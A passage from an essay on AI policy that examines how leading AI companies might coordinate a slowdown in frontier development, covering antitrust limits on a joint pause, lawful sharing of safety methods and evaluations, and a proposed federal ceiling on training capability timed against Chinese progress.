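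In this small exchange, one company acted first and a close rival followed, which is the order Kokotajlo recommends to governments. It worked for a step that required little sacrifice and did not slow anyone down. Neither company has made a similar first move on the speed of development, where going first could lose a company customers and staff before its rivals responded.

Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His argument has some force, because a company that delays a dangerous model on its own needs no deal. But delaying one release does not stop a competitor. Meta is also trying to catch up with the leaders, so a slowdown that froze companies in their current positions would hurt it more than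 them.

### How antitrust law limits a company deal

Anthropic's word "lawful" matters because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit what they sell, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. An agreement to limit training runs is less familiar, so a court might look at it more closely, but the companies would still be agreeing not to compete on the quality of their main product.

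AI companies that agreed to a pause probably could not defend it under antitrust law by arguing that it protected the public from dangerous AI. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because judges may weigh only an agreement's effects on competition.

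Each company can still slow down on its own. Rivals can also jointly ask the government for a law that slows them all, since the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that joint lobbying does not violate the Sherman Act. "Pacing the Frontier" took this approach. Or companies can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable answer would reduce the legal risk, but private plaintiffs and state governments could still go to court.

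Joint work on safety is easier to defend legally than a joint pause. Competitors often set technical standards together, and American law treats joint research relatively leniently. The companies could probably share test methods, warnings about dangerous behaviour and research on controlling AI, as long as they did not also agree on release dates or prices.

### What leading companies could offer close followers

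In theory, a leader can pay a follower to stop, but between companies this is the riskiest offer. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court allowed regulators to challenge payments from a drug company to competitors that had agreed to delay cheaper versions of its drug. A leading AI company that gave a follower money, computing power or model access in return for slower development would invite the same kind of case. A court would therefore first examine the transfers that make a deal most attractive to a follower.

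A leader can lawfully share safety methods and ask for nothing in return. The Center for American Progress argues that better methods for controlling AI are not a lasting competitive advantage, because a company that hoards them only raises the chance that a rival will build something uncontrollable. Sharing them makes a follower's models safer but doesn't slow the follower. Some control methods may also make models more useful, so a leader could give away more than it intended.

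Followers also need reason to believe the leader's warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI could let the evaluators inside their companies publish comparable results on unreleased models, as far as security allows. A follower could then see whether the leader was holding something back or only talking about safety while it trained the next model. The evaluators could also report these results to the government, which would need them to enforce any later limit.

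The leading companies' most valuable offer would be to support a federal rule forbidding every company from training beyond a stated level of dangerous capability until a regulator accepted the safeguards. This ceiling would bind the leaders first. A company three months behind would lose nothing for at least three months and could catch up while the leaders waited, so Meta would have more reason to support a ceiling than a freeze. The leaders would give up their advantage over domestic rivals, but they could stop without being overtaken by a company that refused to sign a voluntary deal.

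American companies would still have to consider Chinese developers, which no American rule on training would bind. With the American lead at about six months, a domestic ceiling could last roughly as long as China needs to catch up, less the time American companies need to restart. If China needs eight to 12 months and the companies need one, the ceiling would have to rise or end after seven to 11 months, unless China had accepted it by then. The companies could include that deadline in their request, so that Washington would know from the start how long it had to persuade China to accept the ceiling.
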